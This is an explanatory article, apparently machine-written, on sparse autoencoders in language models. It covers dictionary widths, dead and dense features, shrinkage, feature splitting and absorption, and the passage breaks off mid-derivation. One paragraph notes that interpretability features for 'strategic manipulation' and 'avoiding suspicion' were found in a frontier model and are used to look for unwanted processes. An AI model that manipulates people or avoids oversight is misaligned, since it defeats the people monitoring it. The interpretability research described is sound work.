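# Noisy, overlapping and artefactual features from sparse autoencoders in frontier language models

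## How a sparse autoencoder produces millions of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list, called a dictionary. Many features fire on recognisable subjects. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience, errors in code and deception.

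SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers use SAE features to look for unwanted processes inside a model, and sometimes to change what the model does. The largest published dictionaries date from 2024 and contain up to 34 million features. It is much less clear how many of those features describe the model. Some never fire, some overlap or hide one another, and some may reflect the SAE's training procedure more than the model. Most of the critical tests used small open models and much smaller dictionaries, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model and dictionary size.

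### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Most SAE work takes this vector from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Other work uses the output of a single component inside a layer, such as the MLP, a block of artificial neurons.

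Reading such a list one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one of them is active.

Sparse autoencoders are motivated by two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the concept is strongly present when the vector extends far along that direction. The direction need not line up with any single neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions. This is possible because a 4,000-dimensional space can hold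 only 4,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

This crowding causes interference. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, rather than the 0 of exact right angles, a vector that carries the first concept at strength 5 and the second not at all still has a reading of 0.5 along the second. If most concepts are absent from most tokens, these false readings stay small and few, and the model can compensate for them. The SAE's sparsity setting therefore rests on a prior assumption about language and the model.

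Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition, but gave up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when superposition was gone. To explain why, they imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and text containing four equally common and mutually exclusive situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Next-token training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations, even though it is harder to interpret. The alternative is to decompose the activity of a model that has already been trained.

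### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector. Templeton and colleagues used this form, in slightly simplified notation:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

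$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token and $F$ is the width, the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ fires. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each feature's activation is either zero or positive. The decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ when it is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds.

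Training adjusts all of these weights to lower a loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty by making every activation smaller and every decoder direction longer, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

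An example with one feature shows how the penalty produces exact zeros. Suppose a decoder direction has length 1 and the activation vector has a component of strength $s$ along it. The feature activation $a$ that minimises $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a component of strength 4 gives an activation of 3, and a component of strength 0.8 gives zero. The penalty removes weak components, as intended, but it also makes the activations for strong components too small, a side effect known as shrinkage.

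The L1 penalty came first, and three newer designs enforce sparsity differently:

- L1, the method above, penalises the sum of the feature activations.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets any activation below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features.
- TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so the average is fixed while a single token may use more features or fewer.

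The last design addresses a weakness in the TopK method, which assigns exactly k features to every token, whether the token is a comma or a key word in a legal argument. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the method, acknowledges this weakness.

The encoder has to recover perhaps a million feature activations from a vector of a few thousand numbers. In general, infinitely many sets of activations fit the same vector, so the problem is solvable only if almost all of the correct activations are zero. Even then, the exact version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a weak solver. A stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles the model's own MLP layers and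 should be roughly as capable.

Researchers run the language model over billions of tokens of text, record the activation vector at one layer for each token, and train the SAE on those vectors. They label the features only after training, by looking at the passages where a feature fires most strongly and writing a label for it, or asking another language model to write one.

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE before training starts. Templeton and colleagues set the width of their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet to 33,554,432 (2 to the power of 25), which is where the figure of 34 million features comes from. If they had doubled the width, the dictionary would have had twice as many entries, but nobody would have learned anything new about the model from the count alone.

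### L0 and explained variance

Researchers report two numbers for almost every published dictionary, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average vector.

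Take activation vectors with only two numbers, and a dictionary of four features whose decoder directions point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). An imperfect SAE processes four tokens:

| Token | Activation vector | Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | right 3, up 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (−4, 2) | left 4, up 1 | (−4, 1) | 1 |
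| 3 | (4, −2) | right 4 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| 4 | (−4, −2) | left 4 | (−4, 0) | 4 |

Six activations over four tokens give an L0 of 1.5. The squared errors add up to 10. The average of the four vectors is (0, 0), and guessing it every time would give a squared error of 20 per token, or 80 in total. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 10/80, or 87.5%.

An explained variance of 87.5% looks healthy, yet "down" never fired, and the reconstructions of tokens 3 and 4 have lost their vertical component entirely. Explained variance measures how closely the reconstructions match the original vectors. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not measure how the error affects the model's output, so it would not show whether the model used the lost component for something important. There is also a trade-off between explained variance and L0. Letting "down" fire at strength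 2 on the last two tokens would raise explained variance to 97.5%, but it would also raise L0 to 2.

### The published dictionaries

The first widely noticed demonstration on a language model was small. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, using 8 billion activation vectors. At the time, it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model.

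Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, using the fine-tuned version that Anthropic was then selling. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer, where they thought abstract concepts were most likely to be found. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was therefore active on an average token, and well over half of the features never fired in a test sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate the number of features per dimension of the activation vector.

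A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a TopK SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens of text. Each stretch of text was only 64 tokens long, which they concede may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A feature that tracks the plot of a long story, or a plan spanning several pages, would have had little chance to appear.

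Dictionaries released since then for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cover more layers, but each is much smaller. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs that together cover every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A suite by McDougall and colleagues, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, covers Google's Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its widest dictionaries have about a million features and exist only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. The accompanying post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends a quarter of that width for most users, with an L0 of 30 to 60.

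Two suites of sparse autoencoders cover Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) spans seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on the instruction-tuned versions, which people chat with, and train on public text so that others can repeat the work.

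| Source | Model | Location | Features per dictionary | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | L1 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | L1, L0 under 300 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | One layer, 5/6 of the way in | 16M | TopK |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer and sublayer | 32K, 128K | Modified TopK |
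| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer; widest at four layers | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU, target L0 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer | 32K to 128K | TopK, L0 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer (first nine only for 8B) | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU, target L0 80 or 160 |

"Millions" has two meanings in this table. For Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, it refers to the features in one dictionary at one layer. The millions in the title of He and colleagues' paper are a total across many dictionaries, with 65,000 features at each of three locations in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, or about 5.5 million. This total counts some concepts many times. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they kept getting features from different layers that represented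 more or less the same concept, and had to devise a way to filter out the repeats.

The smaller widths are used partly because wider dictionaries need more weights. Each feature needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every number in the activation vector. For Qwen3.5-27B, whose activation vector has 5,120 numbers, an 80K dictionary has about 840 million weights. *Qwen-Scope* provides one dictionary for each of the model's 64 layers, so a single set has some 54 billion weights, about twice as many as the model itself.

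Training an SAE requires a model's internal activations, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Gao and colleagues released SAEs for GPT-2, which is old and small, but for GPT-4 they released only a viewer for browsing features. Anthropic has published examples of Claude 3 Sonnet's features but not the model, which outsiders would need to test the features on new text. It still uses SAEs internally. Notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its most capable frontier model to date, mention an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability* lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the SAE's features. There appears to be no SAE that outsiders can run for any closed GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

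SAEs can be trained on very large models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that Goodfire also collected 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts SAE dictionaries for public use, has dictionaries for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and for Olmo 3 32B. Outsiders can check features on models like these, but for Claude and GPT-4 they depend largely on what the developer chose to report.

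### Noise, overlap and artefact

The complaints about large dictionaries fall under three headings that people often run together, although each calls for a different test.

A feature is noisy when some of its activations don't match its apparent meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's 34-million-feature dictionary fires strongly almost only on the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fires more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. An auditor who counted every nonzero activation as a mention of the bridge would often be wrong.

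Features overlap when they respond to some of the same things. In the 1-million-feature dictionary for the same model, one feature responds to transit infrastructure, including bridges, and another to popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge. Both features may be valid, but the overlap makes it harder to tell how the model represents the bridge, and switching off one feature may not remove the concept.

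An artefact is a feature, or the boundary of a feature, that comes from the training method, the data or the random seed. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case in a footnote. An SAE of unlimited width that used exactly one feature per token could place a feature at every point where an activation vector might fall, and so reconstruct everything perfectly. Its L0 would be 1 and its explained variance 100%, the best possible scores, but its features would form a fine grid over the space and reveal nothing about how the model organises it. Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit, but widening a dictionary while holding L0 down is a step towards it, which is a reason not to treat better scores at greater width as proof of better features.

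Determining which fault is at work would require comparing the dictionary with the underlying features, the variables that the model is supposed to represent. Researchers can do this in a toy model because they built those variables into it. No list of the variables exists for a language model, and there may be no single correct list. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

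Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other landmarks. The model might use activation strength to express its confidence that a concept is present, or to separate central examples from related ideas, in which case the weak activations are information rather than noise. The SAE might have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly, which would make the weak activations an artefact. Interference between directions might blur the signal inside Claude itself, in which case the noise would come from the model. Or the feature's label might be slightly wrong. All of these explanations predict strong activations on the bridge and weaker ones on other landmarks, so looking at more examples of the same kind won't show which is right.

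Researchers have had to work with substitutes. The training loss is the easiest to compute. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but said they had little confidence that it was the best measure. Interventions are stronger evidence because the training described above does not use a feature's effect on the model's output. If amplifying the bridge feature makes the model talk about the bridge, this shows that the direction affects the model's output, but not that the model treats the direction as one unit or that the feature fires every time the concept is involved.

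A third approach is to list concepts that a good dictionary should contain and look for them. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, and searched for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. They note that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If no feature matches a listed concept, the dictionary may have missed it, or the model may never have represented it as a single concept.

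## Features that never fire, rarely fire or fire almost everywhere

A dictionary can match a concept only with a feature that fires, and most features in the largest published dictionary don't. At the end of training, Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed silent over a sample of 10 million tokens. Applying their dead rates to the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries gives the number of live features:

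| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The third dictionary is eight times as wide as the second but has only a little more than four times as many live features. The number of live features predicts which concepts get a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with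 about a billion live features to have an even chance.

### How a feature dies

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change to the weight would change the loss. When a feature is inactive on a token, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder weights leaves it inactive. That token therefore provides no gradient for the feature. One such token is harmless, but a feature that is inactive on every token receives no gradient, so its weights don't change.

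Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two reasons a feature may never fire. Its raw score, the value before ReLU, may be negative on every token. In a TopK SAE, the score may instead be positive but never be among the k largest.

They found that many features are dead before training begins. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector, the raw score of a new feature splits into two parts:

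$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second responds to the text. Suppose one number in the activation vector is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that number starts at −10 on every token, and nothing in the text can lift it above zero. A feature with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on every token.

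Simon and colleagues measure this offset by $\gamma$, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Over a test of 100,000 tokens, the expected share of features whose scores are always negative is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$, about a third at $\gamma = 10$, and never more than half. In a TopK SAE, competition between features can raise the total share that never fire much further, up to 99.2% for a dictionary of 8,192 features with 64 active.

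The offset explains why, with the same SAE settings, almost no features died on GPT-2 but over 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. However, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, so the offset is probably not the main reason why very wide language-model dictionaries have dead features. It still can't be ruled out for Sonnet, because Anthropic's later releases omitted the centring step used in its 2023 work.

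*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds two causes that don't depend on the offset. A strong sparsity penalty can silence features early in training, before they have become useful. And once some features cover the common patterns, the rest have little left to contribute. The second cause would affect wide dictionaries most, which fits the Sonnet figures, though three dictionaries are too few to establish it.

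### When silence means rarity

Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how long researchers wait for it to fire. If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of looking dead in a 10-million-token test. The chance is about 0.005% for a feature that fires once per million tokens and 90% for one that fires once per 100 million.

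Real text makes the problem worse because rare subjects come in clusters. Suppose a feature fires ten times in one document and then not again for 100 million tokens. Its average rate is still one in 10 million, but the test detects the feature only if it includes that document, which it has about a 90% chance of missing.

The rarest concepts that the Sonnet dictionary covers reliably appear about once in 12 million tokens. A feature that fired once per mention of such a concept would have a 43% chance of looking dead. Some of the 65% of features counted as dead may therefore be working but rare. A test on a billion tokens would identify most of these, but only Anthropic can run it.

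Other definitions of a dead feature use very different thresholds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an activation rate of 0.01% as an example cutoff, but warns that the threshold should suit the setting. Sonnet's largest dictionary has 11.7 million live features, and fewer than 300 features are active per token, so the average live feature fires less than once in 39,000 tokens, or about 0.0026% of the time. That feature would count as dead under the 0.01% cutoff.

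Low frequency is also a poor guide to quality. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports no correlation between how often features fired and how interpretable they were. One of the clearest features, for an elevated hemidiaphragm, fired on 159 of 500,000 samples. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that many features that looked dead still fired occasionally, and it treats these as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. Rare features may also not reappear when researchers retrain the SAE.

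### Reviving dead features

The first widely used remedy was resampling. Periodically during training, researchers find the dead features and give them new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. A later method, ghost gradients, leaves the weights in place and passes a training signal through a reconstruction made from the dead features. It was unclear why this worked. Tom Conerly reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. Anthropic later noted that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

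Gao and colleagues use a related method, the auxiliary loss, often called AuxK. It works as follows:

1. During training, flag any feature that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the SAE's error on each token, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Take the flagged features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that error.
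4. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2$ to the loss.

The flagged features now receive a gradient that moves them towards whatever the live features fail to reconstruct. This adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that each feature initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. With neither measure, up to 90% of the features died in a 2-million-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small. With both, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in the Sonnet dictionary that is twice as wide.

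A low dead rate shows only that features fire. The auxiliary loss acts on any feature that has not fired for 10 million tokens, so it tends to make truly rare features fire more often. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss even to features that are underused but not yet dead.

AuxK also can't revive some dead features. Simon and colleagues point out that it applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a feature whose score is always negative still gets no gradient. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of features were dead without a remedy and about 25% with AuxK. Almost none were dead when the SAE was centred, meaning that it subtracted the average activation vector, from the start. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one of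 8,192 captured 73.

Later methods can bring the dead rate close to zero, at least in small dictionaries:

- *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used AuxK on Gemini text embeddings and cut the dead features from about 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, although the second figure varied widely between three training runs.
- *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the training itself, with no resampling or auxiliary loss. Dead features fell from about 20% to nearly none in dictionaries of 4,096 features for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.
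- *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) scores features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector. Without an auxiliary loss, this cut the dead rate on Gemma 2 2B from between 54% and 69% to at most 0.1%.

The last result only partly carried over to a larger model. At the middle of the three layers tested in Qwen3-8B, with 16,384 features, cosine scoring only reduced the dead rate from 82.8% to 72.4%. With the auxiliary loss, both the standard and the cosine version had almost no dead features at a width of 65,536. This is why AuxK is still used, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to a method that spans several layers. All these dictionaries are hundreds of times smaller than the one for GPT-4, so these results don't show that near-zero dead rates are achievable with millions of features.

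### Dense features

Some features fire on a large share of tokens. A feature that is active on a third of all tokens appears in almost every paragraph, and readers can rarely work out a label from those passages. Researchers suspected that such features were artefacts of training.

Gao and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small. Two of its densest features tracked a token's position in the text, but others had a near-opposite partner with no apparent meaning. They conjectured that optimisation had failed and that the second feature cancelled spurious activations of the first. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, from Google DeepMind, proposed an extra penalty to discourage dense features. One commenter objected that dense features might be the axes of a space that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them up could improve interpretability scores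 while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are just an artefact of the training procedure. They defined a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, and trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. If dense features were just an artefact, the new SAE should have learned a fresh set, but it learned almost none. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, and the new SAE did learn dense features.

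This is good evidence that something in the model's activity produces dense features, but weaker evidence that any particular dense feature reflects something in the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work, found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learned the same dense subspace but different dense features within it. The subspace therefore seems to come from the model, but the individual dense features are at least partly artefacts of the SAE.

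Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a near-exact opposite, in both encoder and decoder. A simple explanation is that a feature's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions, say from −3 to +3, needs one feature for each side of zero. According to the workshop version, the two members of a pair never fire together. If that also holds in GPT-2 small, the cancellation theory is wrong for that model, because one feature can cancel another only when both are active.

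To find out what the dense features do, Sun and colleagues examined dictionaries of 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found several kinds:

- Position features track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some pairs in the middle layers seem to track the current topic. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.
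- Some features in the late layers regulate the model's confidence. They lie along directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, but add to the length of the activation vector. The model then rescales the vector, which weakens everything else in it and makes the prediction less certain.
- Alphabet features in the last layer promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a given letter.
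- Early features respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" and "of".

The evidence varies in strength. For the confidence features, Sun and colleagues removed the direction and measured the change in the model's uncertainty. The change shrank when they froze the rescaling, which supports the proposed mechanism. For the topic features, they pushed the model along each direction and asked another language model to judge which topic its text now resembled. The judge could usually identify the topic when given examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, it found the casino pair's effect unclear 71% of the time, up from 4%. The pair's meaning may therefore depend on the text, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.

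The paper explains less than half of the dense features. Even that count is somewhat generous, because the categories depend on chosen cutoffs and one category consists of features that align with the direction of greatest variation but have no clear meaning. The paper suggests that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of several sparse features. The unexplained features are too active to ignore. The layer-25 dictionary has only about 100 dense features, but each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten are active per token.

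### Weak activations

Most features fire at many different strengths, and the weaker activations are harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues tested this on four features of Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They collected about 1,000 activations of each and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, use a rubric to rate how well the text matched the feature's description. The strongest activations all matched closely, and weaker ones matched less well. Some weak activations of the transit feature came from mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers had picked these four features for their simple meanings, so a typical feature could do worse. The test also did not measure how often a feature misses text that fits its description.

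The rival explanations for the bridge feature's weak activations, from uncertainty inside the model to a failure of the SAE, apply to all four features. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero made features more specific without increasing the reconstruction error much. The small increase doesn't establish that the weak activations were noise, because removing a weak signal that the model really used could also add little error. The error is a squared quantity, so an activation at a tenth of full strength contributes only about a hundredth as much to it as one at full strength.

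Gao and colleagues describe a clearer case in GPT-2 small, a feature that fires at a strength between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and much more weakly, with no visible pattern, on later tokens. It is active on about 30% of tokens, but only 1.6% of tokens come first in the 64-token stretches they used. About 95% of its activations are therefore weak ones, which they attribute to interference. A threshold of 14 would remove these and leave a sparse feature that fires only on first tokens.

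The L1 penalty makes thresholds difficult to apply during training. It shrinks every activation by the same amount, however strong. With a penalty weight of 2, strengths of 10 and 1.5 become 9 and 0.5, so the stronger activation looks 18 times as large as the weaker one instead of about 7 times as large. This would mislead anyone who reads activation strength as the model's confidence.

Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the SAE's own strengths for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs.

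*Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs for language models, uses a toy model to show how removing false activations can also weaken true ones. Suppose a feature's raw score is about 5 when its concept is present and up to 1 when it is absent. Plain ReLU lets the false readings through. Subtracting 1 from every score removes them, but reduces the true reading to 4. JumpReLU sets everything up to 1 to zero and leaves the 5 unchanged. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced Gated SAEs, which also avoid this shrinkage by computing whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

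No threshold can fully separate true readings from false ones when the two overlap. If interference produces readings of up to 0.5, a cutoff at 0.5 also removes every real instance of the concept that reads below it. TopK discards weak activations, and Gao and colleagues found signs that, in GPT-2 small, it produces fewer spurious activations than an L1 penalty does. But they acknowledge that many randomly chosen activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, don't fit a single meaning.

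## How the pressure for sparsity splits, merges and hides features

Some features fail to activate on text that plainly fits their label. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it activates, so a missing activation is harder to notice than a spurious weak one. Sparsity is often the cause, because the smallest set of features that can reconstruct the model's activations at a token need not match the concepts the model represents there.

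### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that one feature in a narrow dictionary often turns into several more specific ones in a wider dictionary, and called this feature splitting. A feature for punctuation marks, for example, might split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The width of a dictionary therefore overstates the number of concepts in it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that doubled the width of an SAE. Only a third of the features in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

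In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, and a k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k SAE features. The team raised k one step at a time and recorded the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. They counted a split when adding one feature raised F1 by more than 0.03.

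The letter L gave a clear case of splitting in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The dictionary came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier suite of SAEs for Gemma 2. One feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Adding the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, while each feature after that added less than 0.01, so any cutoff between 0.01 and 0.05 would have detected the same split. Sparser dictionaries had more splits.

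Chanin and colleagues don't see a split like this as much of a problem, because both halves are easy to find and the finer distinction may even be useful. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because if the model treats "punctuation mark" as one unit, a dictionary with features only for commas, full stops and question marks has no feature for that unit. Its direction survives only as a component of each narrower feature. Which view is right depends on what the model does with the concept, and a k-sparse probe can't show that. The probe also needs labelled examples, so it can't find splits in concepts that nobody thought to test. Some splits may have little to do with sparsity, because the model never represented the concept as a single direction.

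Sparsity can also merge concepts. Suppose a text describes shapes in ten colours and ten forms, chosen independently. Twenty features would cover every colour and form, with two active per shape. A hundred features, one for each combination such as "red triangle", would need only one active per shape. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. It lowers L0 but requires more features, so a wide dictionary has more room for it. It can happen even if the model represents colour and form separately.

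### Why a general feature goes silent

Feature absorption is more misleading than splitting because the general feature still looks intact but doesn't fire in some of the cases it should cover.

Take a model that represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). On the token "sun", the activation vector is (1, 0). On "short" it is (1, 1), because "short" also starts with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both tokens perfectly:

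| | Separate features | Absorbed features |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the S feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "sun" | S at 1 | S at 1 |
| Active on "short" | S at 1, "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |
| L1 cost on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "short" feature carries both directions, so the S feature has nothing to add on "short" and doesn't fire. Its encoder can do this with weights of (1, −1), which give a score of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty makes the second one preferable. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is the same for both, and L0, which is lower for the absorbed dictionary, so the absorbed dictionary appears better.

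Training can also get there gradually. Let δ be the share of the S direction that the "short" feature has taken over. The L1 cost on "short" is then

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

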